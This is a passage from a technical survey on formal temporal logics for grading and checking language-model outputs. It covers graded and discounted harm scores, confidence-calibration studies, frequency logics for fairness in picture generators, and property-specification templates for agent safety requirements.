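Averaging lets a strength in one place make up for a weakness in another. In the four-sentence answer, "always not harmful" has the grade 0.3 and "eventually a warning" has 0.9. Their minimum is 0.3, but their average is 0.6. With a pass mark of 0.5, averaging would let the answer pass despite the harmful sentence, because the warning is clear. This kind of trade-off might be right for politeness and brevity, but it usually isn't for harm. A developer who wants to weight some requirements can still join the safety requirement to the rest with an ordinary "and".

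Almagor and colleagues discount for delay by multiplying the value of an event by a factor that depends on how many steps away it is. The factor must fall at every step and tend to 0. Two examples are λ^i, for a constant λ between 0 and 1, and 1/(i+1). In their logic the atomic propositions are still true or false, so when an event first occurs at step 3 and λ = 0.9, only the delay reduces the value of discounted "eventually" from 1 to 0.9³ = 0.729. Faella and colleagues define discounted operators for graded propositions as well. For the harm scores, discounted "eventually" with λ = 0.9 is the largest of 0.1, 0.2 × 0.9, 0.7 × 0.81 and 0.3 × 0.729, which is 0.567. With 1/(i+1) the result would be 0.233, so the choice of function matters a good deal.

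A step limit such as F≤5 also favours quick responses, but it treats a response at step 5 as perfect and one at step 6 as no response. Almagor and colleagues object that "near" and "far" are not two separate categories. They therefore keep the ordinary operators and add discounted ones, which lets a formula discount only the part where delay matters:

G(request → F₀.₉ response)

Suppose a user makes requests at steps 0 and 4, and the responses come at steps 1 and 7. The waits are one and three steps, which have values of 0.9 and 0.729. "Always" takes the smaller value, so the grade is 0.729, the value for the slower response. A late request counts as much as an early one because "always" itself has no discount.

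Applying the discount to harm would be a serious mistake, because a long answer that turns dangerous near the end would score almost perfectly. With λ = 0.9, a sentence with a harm score of 1 at step 50 gives "eventually harm" a value of only 0.005 and discounted "always not harmful" a value of 0.995. Almagor and colleagues also consider discounting towards another value, such as ½, for users who are undecided about the distant future rather than pessimistic, but late harm still wouldn't count properly.

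### A degree is not a probability

The harm scores have now produced several numbers. The table below compares the original answer with one whose four sentences all score 0.7.

| Rule | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| "Eventually harm", by maximum | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "Eventually harm", discounted by 0.9 per step | 0.567 | 0.7 |
| Average harm over the steps | 0.325 | 0.7 |
| Probability of harm at some step, if the scores are independent probabilities | 0.849 | 0.992 |
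| Robustness of "harm is always at most 0.5" | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Only the maximum and the robustness give the two answers the same value. The average depends on every step, but it measures something different, namely how harmful the answer is overall. If 96 sentences with a score of 0 followed the original four, the average would drop from 0.325 to 0.013, while the maximum would stay at 0.7. When every score is 0 or 1, the average is the share of steps at which a condition holds, which the next section covers under logics of frequency.

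The fourth row treats the scores as probabilities. If each sentence has the stated probability of being harmful, independently of the others, the answer is free of harm with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.151, so at least one sentence is harmful with probability 0.849. This is larger than any single score because each further sentence is another opportunity for harm. If the scores are instead degrees of harm, a mildly harmful sentence and a fairly harmful one make the answer very harmful only if someone chooses a rule under which harm accumulates.

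Before choosing a rule, an evaluator needs to know whether the labeller's 0.7 is a degree or a probability. If it is a probability, "harmful and not harmful" should always get 0, but the minimum rule gives 0.3. If it is a degree, 0.3 is reasonable, because a borderline sentence belongs partly to both categories.

Even when the scores are probabilities, they don't determine the probability of the formula, because sentences in one answer are rarely independent. A model that has begun to explain something dangerous tends to continue. The probability that at least one sentence is harmful is 0.7 if the harmful cases overlap as much as possible, so that whenever a sentence is harmful, every sentence with a higher score is too. It rises to 1 if they overlap as little as possible, because the four scores add up to more than 1. The maximum score is therefore the lowest probability of harm consistent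 with the scores, and an evaluator who treats it as the actual probability is assuming the best case.

### Other ways to combine scores

Fuzzy logic, which studies truth by degrees, offers other rules for "and", and a graded LTLf like the one Andreoni and colleagues use can in principle be built on any of them. The best known are the minimum, the product, and the Łukasiewicz rule, which adds two grades, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. "Or" is then defined from "and" and negation, and "always" applies "and" across all the steps.

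| Rule for "and" | "Always not harmful" on the four-sentence answer | "Eventually harm" on the same answer | "Always", with 100 steps at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.151 | 0.849 | 0.366 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the grades are read as probabilities, these rows match the cases just discussed, with as much overlap as possible, independence, and as little overlap as possible. If they are read as degrees, the rules differ mainly in how they treat small shortfalls. The minimum counts only the largest shortfall, while the Łukasiewicz rule adds them up, so a hundred sentences that each fall short by 0.01 bring the grade to 0. But the Łukasiewicz rule restores the law that "harmful or not harmful" has the value 1.

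A change at any step changes the product, which helps with ranking and with training a model to improve its score, whereas the minimum depends only on the worst step. But if a requirement that scores 0.7 is written twice, the product drops to 0.49, while the minimum stays at 0.7. The product also gives long answers lower scores than short ones of the same quality, so the same pass mark can't be used for both.

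LogSTOP is a scoring method based on products, which it computes by adding logarithms to avoid numbers too small for the computer to represent. Khare and colleagues designed it for video and speech, where a detector gives each frame or segment a score that can be noisy. The result is the logarithm of the probability that a sequence meets the formula if three assumptions hold: events at different times are independent, the detector's scores are true probabilities, and the parts of the formula are independent of one another. Khare and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions rarely hold. For example, events at different times are not independent in video, because a car in one frame is very likely to be in the next.

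To reduce noise, LogSTOP divides the sequence into short windows and averages the scores within each one. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 for a car in three consecutive frames become 0.63, which is sensible because a car doesn't vanish for a single frame. The same reasoning doesn't apply to text, where a single harmful sentence between two harmless ones may be real. With windows of two sentences, the harm scores in the four-sentence answer become 0.15 and 0.5, and the probability of harm under the three assumptions falls from 0.849 to 0.575.

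LogSTOP also adjusts its passing threshold to the length of the sequence. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would reject a seven-frame clip in which every frame scores 0.9 for "car", because the product of the scores is 0.478. Khare and colleagues instead set the threshold to the score the formula would get if every detection score were 0.5, capped at 0.5. For "always" over four steps, the threshold is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. In our example without smoothing, "always not harmful" scores 0.151 and passes, even though one sentence has a harm score of 0.7. That leniency may suit video search, but not a safety check, where "always" is meant to rule out even one harmful sentence.

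Khare and colleagues tested how well LogSTOP decides whether a video clip matches a query, using 7,468 clips and queries built from 15 formula patterns. Accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching clips, was 0.79 with LogSTOP and 0.77 when they replaced its rules with STL robustness. The gap was wider when ranking videos by relevance. Mean average precision, which is higher when relevant videos come near the top, was 0.64 with LogSTOP and 0.52 with robustness. This fits the objection about ties, which hurt a ranking more than a yes-or-no decision. None of the experiments used text.

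### From one output to a distribution of outputs

A language model can produce many runs, each with its own grade. Faella and colleagues extend QLTL to Markov chains whose states carry graded propositions, and define the value of a formula as the expected grade of a randomly drawn run. A QLTL grade can only be one of the scores in the chain or 1 minus one of them, so there are finitely many possible grades. The expected value is therefore the sum of each possible grade multiplied by its probability.

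The six-state chain from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose that a labeller gives the state "harm" a harm score of 0.9, "comply" 0.2, "warn" 0.1 and the others 0. For "eventually harm", the three harmful runs have the grade 0.9 and a total probability of 0.245. The run that begins to comply, warns and ends safely has the grade 0.2 and probability 0.09. The safe refusal has the grade 0. The expected grade is:

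0.9 × 0.245 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.2385

This expected grade happens to be close to 0.245, the probability of reaching the state "harm", but it is a different quantity. If the labeller had scored the harmful endings at 0.4, the expected grade would have been 0.116, even though the model would have reached those endings just as often.

An expected grade, like an expected count, can be the same for a chatbot whose answers are all mildly harmful and one whose answers are mostly harmless but occasionally very harmful. The probability that the grade is at least some chosen value v can distinguish them. In the six-state chain, this probability for the harm grade is 0.335 for v = 0.2, 0.245 for v = 0.5 and 0 for v = 0.95. Reporting it for several values of v is more informative than reporting the expected grade, which is the area under the curve when the probability is plotted against v from 0 to 1.

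When grades are combined using only minimum and maximum, no new logic is needed to find the probability that a grade is at least v. For example, "eventually harm" has a grade of at least 0.5 exactly when some step has a harm score of at least 0.5, so an evaluator can treat "harm score of at least 0.5" as an ordinary true-or-false proposition, harm₀.₅, and compute P=?[F harm₀.₅]. The same method works for longer formulas once they are rewritten so that every negation stands directly in front of an atomic proposition. "Not harmful, to a degree of at least v" then means a harm score of at most 1 − v. The method fails for averages, products and discounts because they mix scores from different steps or change their size.

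Each output should be graded before averaging, because averaging first can give the wrong result. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, one with harm scores of 0.8 and 0 at its two steps, the other with 0 and 0.8. Each answer has a grade of 0.8 for "eventually harm", so the expected grade is 0.8. Averaging the scores at each step first gives 0.4 and 0.4, and the maximum of these is 0.4, half the correct value.

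When a system has choices with no probabilities attached, Almagor and colleagues give it the lowest grade of any of its runs. The published definition by Faella and colleagues uses the highest grade, although their algorithm searches for the lowest. For a requirement such as "always not harmful", only the lowest grade gives a guarantee that covers every run.

### Grading a model's confidence while it reasons

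Two studies have applied signal temporal logic to language models by treating confidence as the signal. In both, a model reasons in steps before answering a question, and each step receives a confidence value. The studies then use the robustness of temporal formulas over these values to estimate the probability that the final answer is correct.

The studies measure the quality of these estimates mainly by expected calibration error. An evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If answers with a confidence of about 0.8 are right 60 per cent of the time, the gap is about 0.2. The studies also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.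 Lower values of both measures indicate better estimates.

In June 2025, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, tested three formulas, where c is the confidence at a step and Δc is its change from the previous step:

- "Eventually confident": F(c > τ)
- "Never drops sharply": G(Δc ≥ −ε)
- "Locally smooth": G(|Δc| ≤ δ)

The study used the robustness of each formula, with negative values set to 0, as the confidence estimate. It tested one model, Qwen-7B, on 432 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance examination and two rewritten versions of each, for a total of 1,296. The formulas were applied to confidence values taken from token probabilities, the model's assessment of itself, or its internal states. The study also tried four ways of smoothing these values first, such as capping each one at the lowest earlier value plus a small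 margin.

The baselines were the confidence of a single-step answer, the average confidence over the reasoning steps, and two standard ways to correct confidence after the fact, temperature scaling and histogram binning. The table gives calibration errors. For the average and the formulas, it shows the best result with or without smoothing.

| Method | Token probabilities | Self-assessment | Internal states |
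|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step confidence | 0.324 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.173 |
| Histogram binning | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.185 |
| Average over steps | 0.107 | 0.486 | 0.573 |
| Eventually confident | 0.174 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Never drops sharply | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Locally smooth | 0.122 | 0.076 | 0.083 |

The formulas helped most with self-assessment and internal states, where the raw confidence was far too high. With token probabilities, the smoothed average did better than any formula, but the difference is small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The comparison with histogram binning favours the formulas, because each formula's figure is the best of five versions and histogram binning had only one.

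The Brier scores are less encouraging. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 produces a Brier score of exactly 0.25, however many answers are right. The combination with the lowest calibration error, 0.056, has a Brier score of 0.253 in the results table. (The paper's text also gives the Brier score as 0.056, apparently by mistake.) For self-assessment and internal states, all the formulas have Brier scores between 0.234 and 0.257.

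Mao and colleagues tuned τ, ε and δ on a separate validation set, which may explain part of the improvement. If confidence stays constant throughout the reasoning, the smallest change is 0 and the robustness of "never drops sharply" is exactly ε, whether confidence is 0.2 or 0.95. A well-chosen ε can therefore bring the estimates close to the overall share of correct answers without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

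The second study, *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, January 2026), learned its formulas from data. It took the average token probability in each reasoning step as the signal and searched combinations of 14 basic patterns for formulas that separate correct from incorrect answers. Patterns it often linked to correct answers include confidence that stays above a threshold throughout, G(s ≥ μ), or over the last few steps. Patterns linked to wrong answers include confidence that falls below a threshold at some step, F(s ≤ μ), and a sharp drop, F(Δ ≤ −ε).

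Almost all of this method's numerical settings, including the thresholds, the time windows and the curve that converts robustness into a probability, are fitted to answers labelled correct or incorrect. In the main version, a small neural network takes the question and the confidence signal as input and sets these parameters for each question. The programs also replace minimum and maximum with smooth approximations so training can adjust the parameters gradually.

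The experiments covered three models and four sets of questions: SciQ (science), CLadder (causal reasoning), mathematics questions from the Chinese entrance examination, and Big-Bench-Hard (various difficult reasoning tasks). The five baselines estimated confidence from token probabilities, relevance-weighted token probabilities, the model's self-assessment, agreement between repeated answers, and the model's internal states. In each cell below, the first number is the temporal method's calibration error and the second is the best baseline's.

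| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.005 / 0.010 | 0.048 / 0.044 | 0.054 / 0.043 |
| CLadder | 0.035 / 0.200 | 0.018 / 0.096 | 0.009 / 0.026 |
| Mathematics | 0.109 / 0.064 | 0.131 / 0.060 | 0.103 / 0.292 |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 0.052 / 0.197 | 0.039 / 0.186 | 0.012 / 0.242 |

The temporal method has the lower error in eight of the twelve cases, including all six on CLadder and Big-Bench-Hard. For InternalInspector, the baseline that uses internal states, the paper reports a calibration error of 0.995 and a Brier score of 0.001 with Gemma on Big-Bench-Hard. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a Brier score can't be lower than the square of the calibration error. Without InternalInspector, the temporal method would have the lower error in nine cases.

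A well-calibrated method can still fail to spot wrong answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and an estimator gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, the calibration error is 0, but the estimates are useless for choosing which answers to check. Mao and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. For Llama on CLadder, the calibration error is 0.009 and the AUROC is 0.519. For Qwen on SciQ, the calibration error is 0.005 and the AUROC is 0.521, while agreement between repeated answers has an AUROC of 0.789. The temporal method's highest AUROC is 0.836, for Gemma on mathematics, but its calibration error there is also the highest of the twelve.

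The learned formulas don't transfer well between subjects either. When Mao and colleagues applied all the formulas learned for Qwen on Big-Bench-Hard to SciQ, the calibration error was 0.506, compared with 0.005 for formulas learned on SciQ itself. The patterns for wrong answers were more alike across the four sets of questions than the patterns for correct ones, and reusing only the wrong-answer patterns gave an error of 0.176. Applying the method to a new kind of question therefore requires labelled answers to questions of that kind.

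A good confidence pattern doesn't show that the reasoning is right. The formulas depend only on how confident the model was when it wrote each step, and a model can be as confident in a familiar mistake as in a correct step. *Temporalizing Confidence* gives the example of a question about vectors that Qwen-7B answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.98 by all three measures. Neither study checked the individual steps. Both counted a response as correct if it ended with the right option, even if the reasoning contained an error and the final choice was lucky. To grade the reasoning itself, the labeller would have to score whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and "always valid" would then have the grade of the weakest step.

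## Measuring how often something happens in a series of outputs

A grade describes one output, but some requirements, such as "half of the generated pictures of engineers show women", apply only to a collection. This requirement concerns the share of women in one finite series, not the generator's probabilities. A generator that shows a woman with probability 0.5 shows women in exactly three of six pictures only 31 per cent of the time, while one that shows a woman with probability 0.25 does so 13 per cent of the time.

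Antonelli and colleagues extend LTLf with operators for such shares and call the result LTLFS, the linear temporal logic of frequencies on finite series. Their example is the picture generator from the first section. Each picture independently shows a man with probability 0.75, and the target is an equal split in six pictures. In the training pictures, 66 per cent of the engineers are men, but the training data alone don't determine the generator's probabilities, and somebody has to choose the target.

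### The target and the series that meet it

A model in LTLFS consists of n ordered steps, a target share for each category, the set of all series of length n that meet the target exactly (the compatible series), and the observed series. For example, six pictures that each show a man or a woman can form 64 possible series. If the target is half men and half women, the compatible series are the 20 that contain three of each.

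The labeller has to put the picture at each step into exactly one category. A picture that shows nobody, or a man and a woman together, needs its own category and target share.

The logic adds five operators to those of LTLf. Step numbers start at 1 here, so m is also the number of pictures so far.

| Formula | True at step m when |
|---|---|
| □q φ | φ is true at a share of at least q of the first m steps |
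| ⊙q φ | the number of the first m steps at which φ is true, divided by n, is at least q |
| ■q φ | in at least one compatible series, φ is true at a share of at least q of the first m steps |
| ★q φ | there is a step at which φ is true in a share of at least q of the compatible series |
| ▷q φ | m is less than n, the observed series is compatible, and φ is true at step m+1 in a share of at least q of the compatible series that have the same first m steps |

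Many other papers use □ for "always", which is a different operator. An equals sign in the subscript, as in □=1/2 woman, means a share of exactly the stated size. For a plain category, ★ gives the target, so ★=1/2 woman is true in the example.

The operator ■ is easy to misread because two formulas that use it can be true because of different series. After three pictures, ■1 man and ■1 woman are both true, since one compatible series begins with three men and another begins with three women. Expressing a claim about two shares in the same series requires nested operators.

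Counting is enough to compute a final share, but the temporal operators become useful when the order of the pictures matters too. Three men followed by three women is a balanced series, but a user who stops after three pictures has seen only men. The formula X G □1/4 woman requires women to make up at least a quarter of the pictures so far at every step from the second onwards, and this series violates it. The order of the operators also affects what a formula means. X □1/2 woman requires at least half of the pictures up to and including the next one to show women, while □1/2 X woman requires at least half of the pictures so far to be immediately followed by a picture of a woman.

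### Four questions about an unfinished series

Before the series is complete, an evaluator can ask whether it conforms to the target now, whether it can still conform at the end, how likely that is, and what the next picture must be for that to happen. Here are the answers for several beginnings of the six-picture series, with M for a man and W for a woman.

| Pictures so far | Balanced now? | Can the final series be balanced? | Probability of a balanced final series | Chance that the next picture is a woman, given a balanced final series |
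|---|---|---|---|---|
| M W W M | yes | yes | 0.375 | 1/2 |
| M W W M M | no | yes | 0.25 | 1 |
| M M M | no | yes | 1/64, or about 0.016 | 1 |
| W W W | no | yes | 0.422 | 0 |
| M M M M | no | no | 0 | undefined |

The first question needs only □. After M W W M, □=1/2 woman is true.

For the second, ⊙ gives the number of men so far as a fraction of the whole series, and ★ gives the fraction that the target allows. The target can still be met as long as no category has exceeded its allowed fraction. After four men, ⊙4/6 man is true and ★4/6 man is false, so no later picture can make the series meet the target, and the user could stop generating.

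The third question requires the generator's probabilities. If the series needs k more men in the remaining n − m pictures, and each picture shows a man with probability p, the probability of meeting the target is:

C(n−m, k) × pᵏ × (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n−m, k) is the number of ways to place k men among the remaining pictures. After M W W M, exactly one of the two remaining pictures must show a man, which has probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. After three men, the remaining three pictures must all show women, which has probability 0.25³ = 1/64. Antonelli and colleagues prove a version for any number of categories.

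A series that is balanced now can be less likely to end balanced than one that isn't. After three women, the probability of ending balanced is 0.75³, or 0.422, compared with 0.375 after the balanced beginning. This is because the generator produces mostly men, and the first series needs only men to balance it, while the second still needs another woman. An evaluator who raises an alarm whenever the current share is off target would stop the series that is more likely to end balanced.

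The fourth question is how likely the next picture is to show a woman, given that the final series will be balanced. This chance is the number of women still needed divided by the number of pictures still to come. After M W W it is 1/3, because two men and one woman remain. The generator's bias does not affect this chance, because every ending that balances the series contains the same numbers of men and women and is therefore equally likely. The condition does not change the generator, which still shows a woman with probability 0.25.

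The definition of ▷ makes live monitoring difficult because it requires the whole observed series to be compatible, including pictures that don't exist yet. If the series ends up unbalanced, every ▷ formula was false from the first step. A monitor therefore has to compute the conditional probability from the pictures so far and leave open whether the condition will hold.

In *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI*, Buda, Primiero and colleagues (2026) develop a companion logic, CTLF, in which the series branches at each picture. For the same balanced beginning, two of the four possible endings meet the target, so they give the probability of success as 1/2. That is correct only if men and women are equally likely, but their example starts from a training set with 75 per cent men. In their informal discussion, they instead put the odds of a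 man in the fifth picture at 13 to 3, as if the generator drew without replacement from a stock of 15 men and 5 women, which would make the probability of success 0.325. The three answers of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.325 come from the same four pictures and differ only in the assumed generator.

When a series misses its target, a developer can remove some outputs. Antonelli and colleagues give an example of twelve pictures, nine of men and three of women, in which the largest balanced selection has six. LTLFS can check the series before and after the removal, but the removal is a separate step. It also wastes outputs, because a generator that shows women a quarter of the time needs twelve pictures on average to produce three of women.

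### Other ways to put a share into a formula

Frequency LTL relaxes the "until" operator. Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2020), in *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*, define φ U≥r ψ as true when ψ holds at some later position and φ holds at a share of at least r of the positions before it. Ordinary "until" is the case r = 1. In their example, the formula is a U≥1/2 b and the run begins c, b, a, a, b, b. The formula is true because the share of a before the second b is 2/4, even though it is 0 before the first b and 2/5 before the third.

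This freedom to choose the end point is risky in a fairness check because a series that is balanced at one moment and lopsided afterwards can still pass. Using a proposition that is true only at the end of the series avoids this problem. If "end" is true immediately after the sixth picture, woman U≥1/2 end requires at least three of the six pictures to show women. But frequency LTL has no set of compatible series, so it can't express whether an unfinished series could still reach a target.

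The logic in Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn's *"Most of" Leads to Undecidability* (2020) works on finite runs, and its thresholds apply only to earlier positions, as with □. One operator requires a formula to hold at no less than half of those positions, and another lets the threshold be any percentage.

For systems that run indefinitely, *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) replaces "always" with an operator that requires a formula to hold with at least a given long-run frequency. This operator suits a server that may fail occasionally, but it is no use for a series of six pictures, because a finite beginning has no effect on a long-run frequency.

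The logics so far attach a share to a single run. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2011), in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking*, combine shares with probabilities across runs. Their logic, PFTL, places a frequency operator Q inside the P operator familiar from PCTL:

P≥0.9[Q≥0.4⟨woman | engineer⟩], over steps 0 to 99

This means that, with probability at least 0.9, women make up at least 40 per cent of the pictures of engineers among the first 100 outputs. For the six-picture generator, the probability that at least half of the pictures show women is 0.169, and the probability of exactly half is 0.132.

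If a series contains no engineers, no output meets the condition after the vertical bar, and Q is true by definition, whatever the threshold. A generator that refused every request for an engineer would therefore satisfy the formula with probability 1, so a report should also give the number of outputs that met the condition.

A combined formula can also allow occasional failures. In the earlier dialogue with ten requests, the probability that all ten get immediate answers is 0.904, while the probability that at least nine do is 0.996.

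### What a computer can decide

Counting makes some automatic checks impossible. A developer with several requirements may want to know whether any run can meet all of them, which is a question of satisfiability. An algorithm can always answer this for LTLf, but the problem is undecidable for frequency LTL, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula.

Bollig and colleagues prove this by using formulas to describe a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that can grow without limit. The run represents each counter as a row of symbols, so the number 3 becomes three squares. The formula must ensure that the run copies each row correctly from one stage to the next, however long the row is. It can do this with two "at least half" requirements. If at least half of the symbols in a stretch are white, at least half are grey, and none is both, then the numbers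 of white and grey symbols are equal. The formula has a satisfying run exactly when the machine reaches its final instruction, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. The erratum corrects a mistake in the original 2012 proof without changing the theorem.

The table summarises the results for satisfiability and model checking. Its entries for the decidable fragments of the first two logics follow the survey of related work by Antonelli and colleagues.

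| Logic | General result | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency LTL | satisfiability is undecidable | satisfiability is decidable for a fragment without negated or nested frequency operators |
| Past percentages on finite runs | satisfiability and model checking are undecidable, even with "eventually" as the only other temporal operator | both are decidable if percentage operators are neither nested nor negated |
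| Long-run frequency (Forejt and Krčál) | on Markov chains, computing the probability of a formula is as hard as for ordinary LTL | for systems that also involve choices, a method exists for a restricted case |
| PFTL | no model-checking method for the full logic, but no proof of undecidability either | exact calculation for one fragment on finite Markov chains, and sampling for another with bounded time |
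| LTLFS | model checking and other decision problems left open | for a fixed length and fixed categories, a program can try every series |

The operator □1/2 differs from the past-majority operator only in that it also counts the current step. Since LTLFS can also express "eventually", its satisfiability problem is probably undecidable when the length of the series is not fixed.

We can still check an existing series by counting, since an undecidability result applies to questions about all possible runs of unlimited length. Even with a fixed length, listing the compatible series soon becomes impractical, as there are about 10²⁹ balanced series of 100 pictures. For plain categories, the formulas given earlier make listing them unnecessary.

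In the PFTL fragment with an exact method, Q applies only to formulas that are true or false at a state. The algorithm by Tomita and colleagues therefore only has to keep count of the steps that met the condition and how many of those also had the required property. It computes the probability of each pair of counts and adds up the probabilities of the pairs that meet the threshold. Translating the share into ordinary "next" formulas would also work for a bounded series, but the formula can double in size with each extra step.

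### Exact targets and uncertain generators

Antonelli and colleagues report no implementation or experiment. Their only examples are coin tosses and the imagined picture generator, so how well the logic works on real outputs is unknown, though some problems can be predicted from the definitions.

One is that the target must be an exact number of outputs. Half of seven pictures is not a whole number, so no compatible series exists. The training data's split of 66 to 34 could serve as a target only for series whose length is a multiple of 50. Exact targets also become harder to meet as the series grows, even for a generator with no bias at all. A tolerance band behaves better:

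| Requirement | Generator shows a woman with probability 0.5 | Generator shows a woman with probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 women in 6 | 0.313 | 0.132 |
| From 2 to 4 women in 6 | 0.781 | 0.461 |
| Exactly 50 women in 100 | 0.080 | 0.00000005 |
| From 40 to 60 women in 100 | 0.965 | 0.0007 |

With 100 pictures, the unbiased generator almost always meets the band requirement and the biased one almost never does, whereas both fail the exact target. With six pictures, no requirement in the table separates the two generators well. The requirement therefore needs to specify the length of the series as well as the width of the band.

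LTLFS can express a band for a finished series. At the last of 100 steps, □0.4 woman ∧ □0.4 man means that the series contains 40 to 60 women. The prediction operators are harder to adapt, because series within a band contain different numbers of women and are no longer equally likely. Suppose that the six-picture series begins M W W M M and the band allows two to four women. The next picture may show a man or a woman, so counting the allowed series would give each a probability of 1/2, but the generator will show a man with probability 0.75.

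Checking whether the series conforms now, and whether it still can, requires only the labels and the target. Calculating the probability of success also requires knowing how likely the generator is to produce each label. If a developer estimated the 0.75 from 100 earlier pictures, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.83. The probability of balance after three men would then lie between 0.005 and 0.036.

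It also depends on the outputs being independent. Outputs from separate requests with the same prompt and settings, and no shared history, are nearly independent, but those within one conversation may not be, because earlier outputs can influence later ones. Suppose a generator shows men and women equally often in the long run but repeats the previous category with probability 0.9. After M W W M, the chance that the next two pictures leave the series balanced is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10, while the formula for independent pictures gives 0.5. A Markov chain whose states record the previous picture can represent this dependence. The PFTL algorithm works on such a chain without assuming independence, but someone still has to estimate the chain's probabilities.

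## Writing safety requirements from templates

Ordinary requirements can need long formulas. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. Expressing this in linear temporal logic takes five nested "until" operators. An agent that may use a search tool at most twice between a question and its answer needs a similar formula. A property template is a reusable formula with blanks, so an expert has to work out the difficult part only once.

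### Patterns and scopes

Dwyer and colleagues divide a requirement into a pattern, which is what must or must not happen, and a scope, which is the part of the run where the pattern applies. To find out whether a small set of patterns is enough, they collected 555 requirements from at least 35 sources, covering hardware, communication protocols, avionics, databases and other systems, and matched each requirement to a pattern by hand.

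| Pattern | Meaning | Requirements matched |
|---|---|---|
| Response | whenever P occurs, Q follows | 245 |
| Universality | P holds throughout | 119 |
| Absence | P never occurs | 85 |
| Precedence | P occurs only after Q | 26 |
| Existence | P occurs at least once | 26 |
| Response chain | a sequence of events follows another sequence | 8 |
| Precedence chain | a sequence of events occurs only after another sequence | 1 |
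| Bounded existence | P occurs exactly, at least or at most k times | 1 |
| No match | | 44 |

The patterns covered 511 of the 555 requirements, or 92 per cent. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the requirements. They wrote 139 of those after the pattern system existed, and all 139 matched. Without those 139, the patterns still covered 372 of 416, or 89 per cent. The survey doesn't show that people who use patterns write more correct formulas. Dwyer and colleagues believe they do, but say that only experiments with people could settle it.

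A scope can be the whole run, the part before an event R, the part after an event Q, the part between Q and R, or the part after Q until R. About 80 per cent of the collected requirements applied to the whole run. The main exceptions were absence requirements, where 44 of 85 were limited to part of the run, and existence requirements, where 14 of 26 were. Many safety requirements for language models are absence requirements limited to part of the run, because an action such as sending a message is usually forbidden only in certain circumstances.

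The 1999 patterns contain no probabilities. Grunske (2008), in *Specification patterns for probabilistic quality properties*, added a catalogue of probabilistic patterns, ProProST, based on 152 properties from academic examples and 48 from real avionic, defence and automotive systems. Its structured English grammar limits the user to sentences that have a definite translation into a probabilistic temporal logic. Autili, Grunske and colleagues (2015), in *Aligning Qualitative, Real-Time, and Probabilistic Property Specification Patterns*, combined the patterns for order, time limits and probability in one catalogue and added 40 new or extended patterns. Their tool, PSPWizard, turns a completed pattern into a formula in the temporal logic that the user chooses. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) continues this approach, in which the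 user writes in restricted English and a program produces the formula.

### Eight templates for language models

In the table below, each step is one message or one tool call, except in the last row, where each step is the answer to a separate request.

| Template | Requirement | Formula | Violated when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | The model produces no harmful content | G ¬harm | any step is harmful, even if the model later retracts it |
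| Absence after an event | Once the user asks for no more messages, the agent sends none | G(stop → G ¬send) | the agent sends a message after the request |
| Existence | The agent reports what it did | F report | the run ends without a report |
| Precedence | The agent deletes nothing before the user confirms | ¬delete W confirm | a deletion occurs and no confirmation has occurred by then |
| Response | Within three messages of a sign of self-harm, the model refers the user to help | G(sign → F≤3 referral) | three messages pass, or the run ends, without a referral |
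| Persistence | The model does not reverse a refusal under pressure | G(refuse → (¬comply W new-reason)) | the model complies although the user has only repeated the request or insisted |
| Bounded existence | The agent makes at most one payment | G(pay → ¬X F pay) | the agent makes a second payment |
| Frequency bound | The model answers at least 95 per cent of 200 harmless requests | □0.95 answer, at step 200 | the model refuses 11 or more of them |

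The first seven formulas are each true or false of a single run. To limit how often a model may violate one, we put it inside a P operator, as in P≥0.999[¬delete W confirm]. The last formula already describes a series of outputs, using the frequency operator from the previous section.

The precedence template lets the agent delete any number of files after one confirmation, because weak until places no restriction on steps after the confirmation. Dwyer and colleagues warn that neither precedence nor response pairs events one to one. If every deletion needs its own confirmation, the requirement has to start again after each deletion. The propositions should also name the file, or a confirmation for one file will permit the deletion of another.

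Their own formula for precedence, F P → (¬P U (Q ∧ ¬P)), requires Q to come strictly before P, while the version in the table also accepts a confirmation and a deletion at the same step. This matters if the evaluator treats a user message and the agent's reaction to it as a single step, because the labels then don't show which came first.

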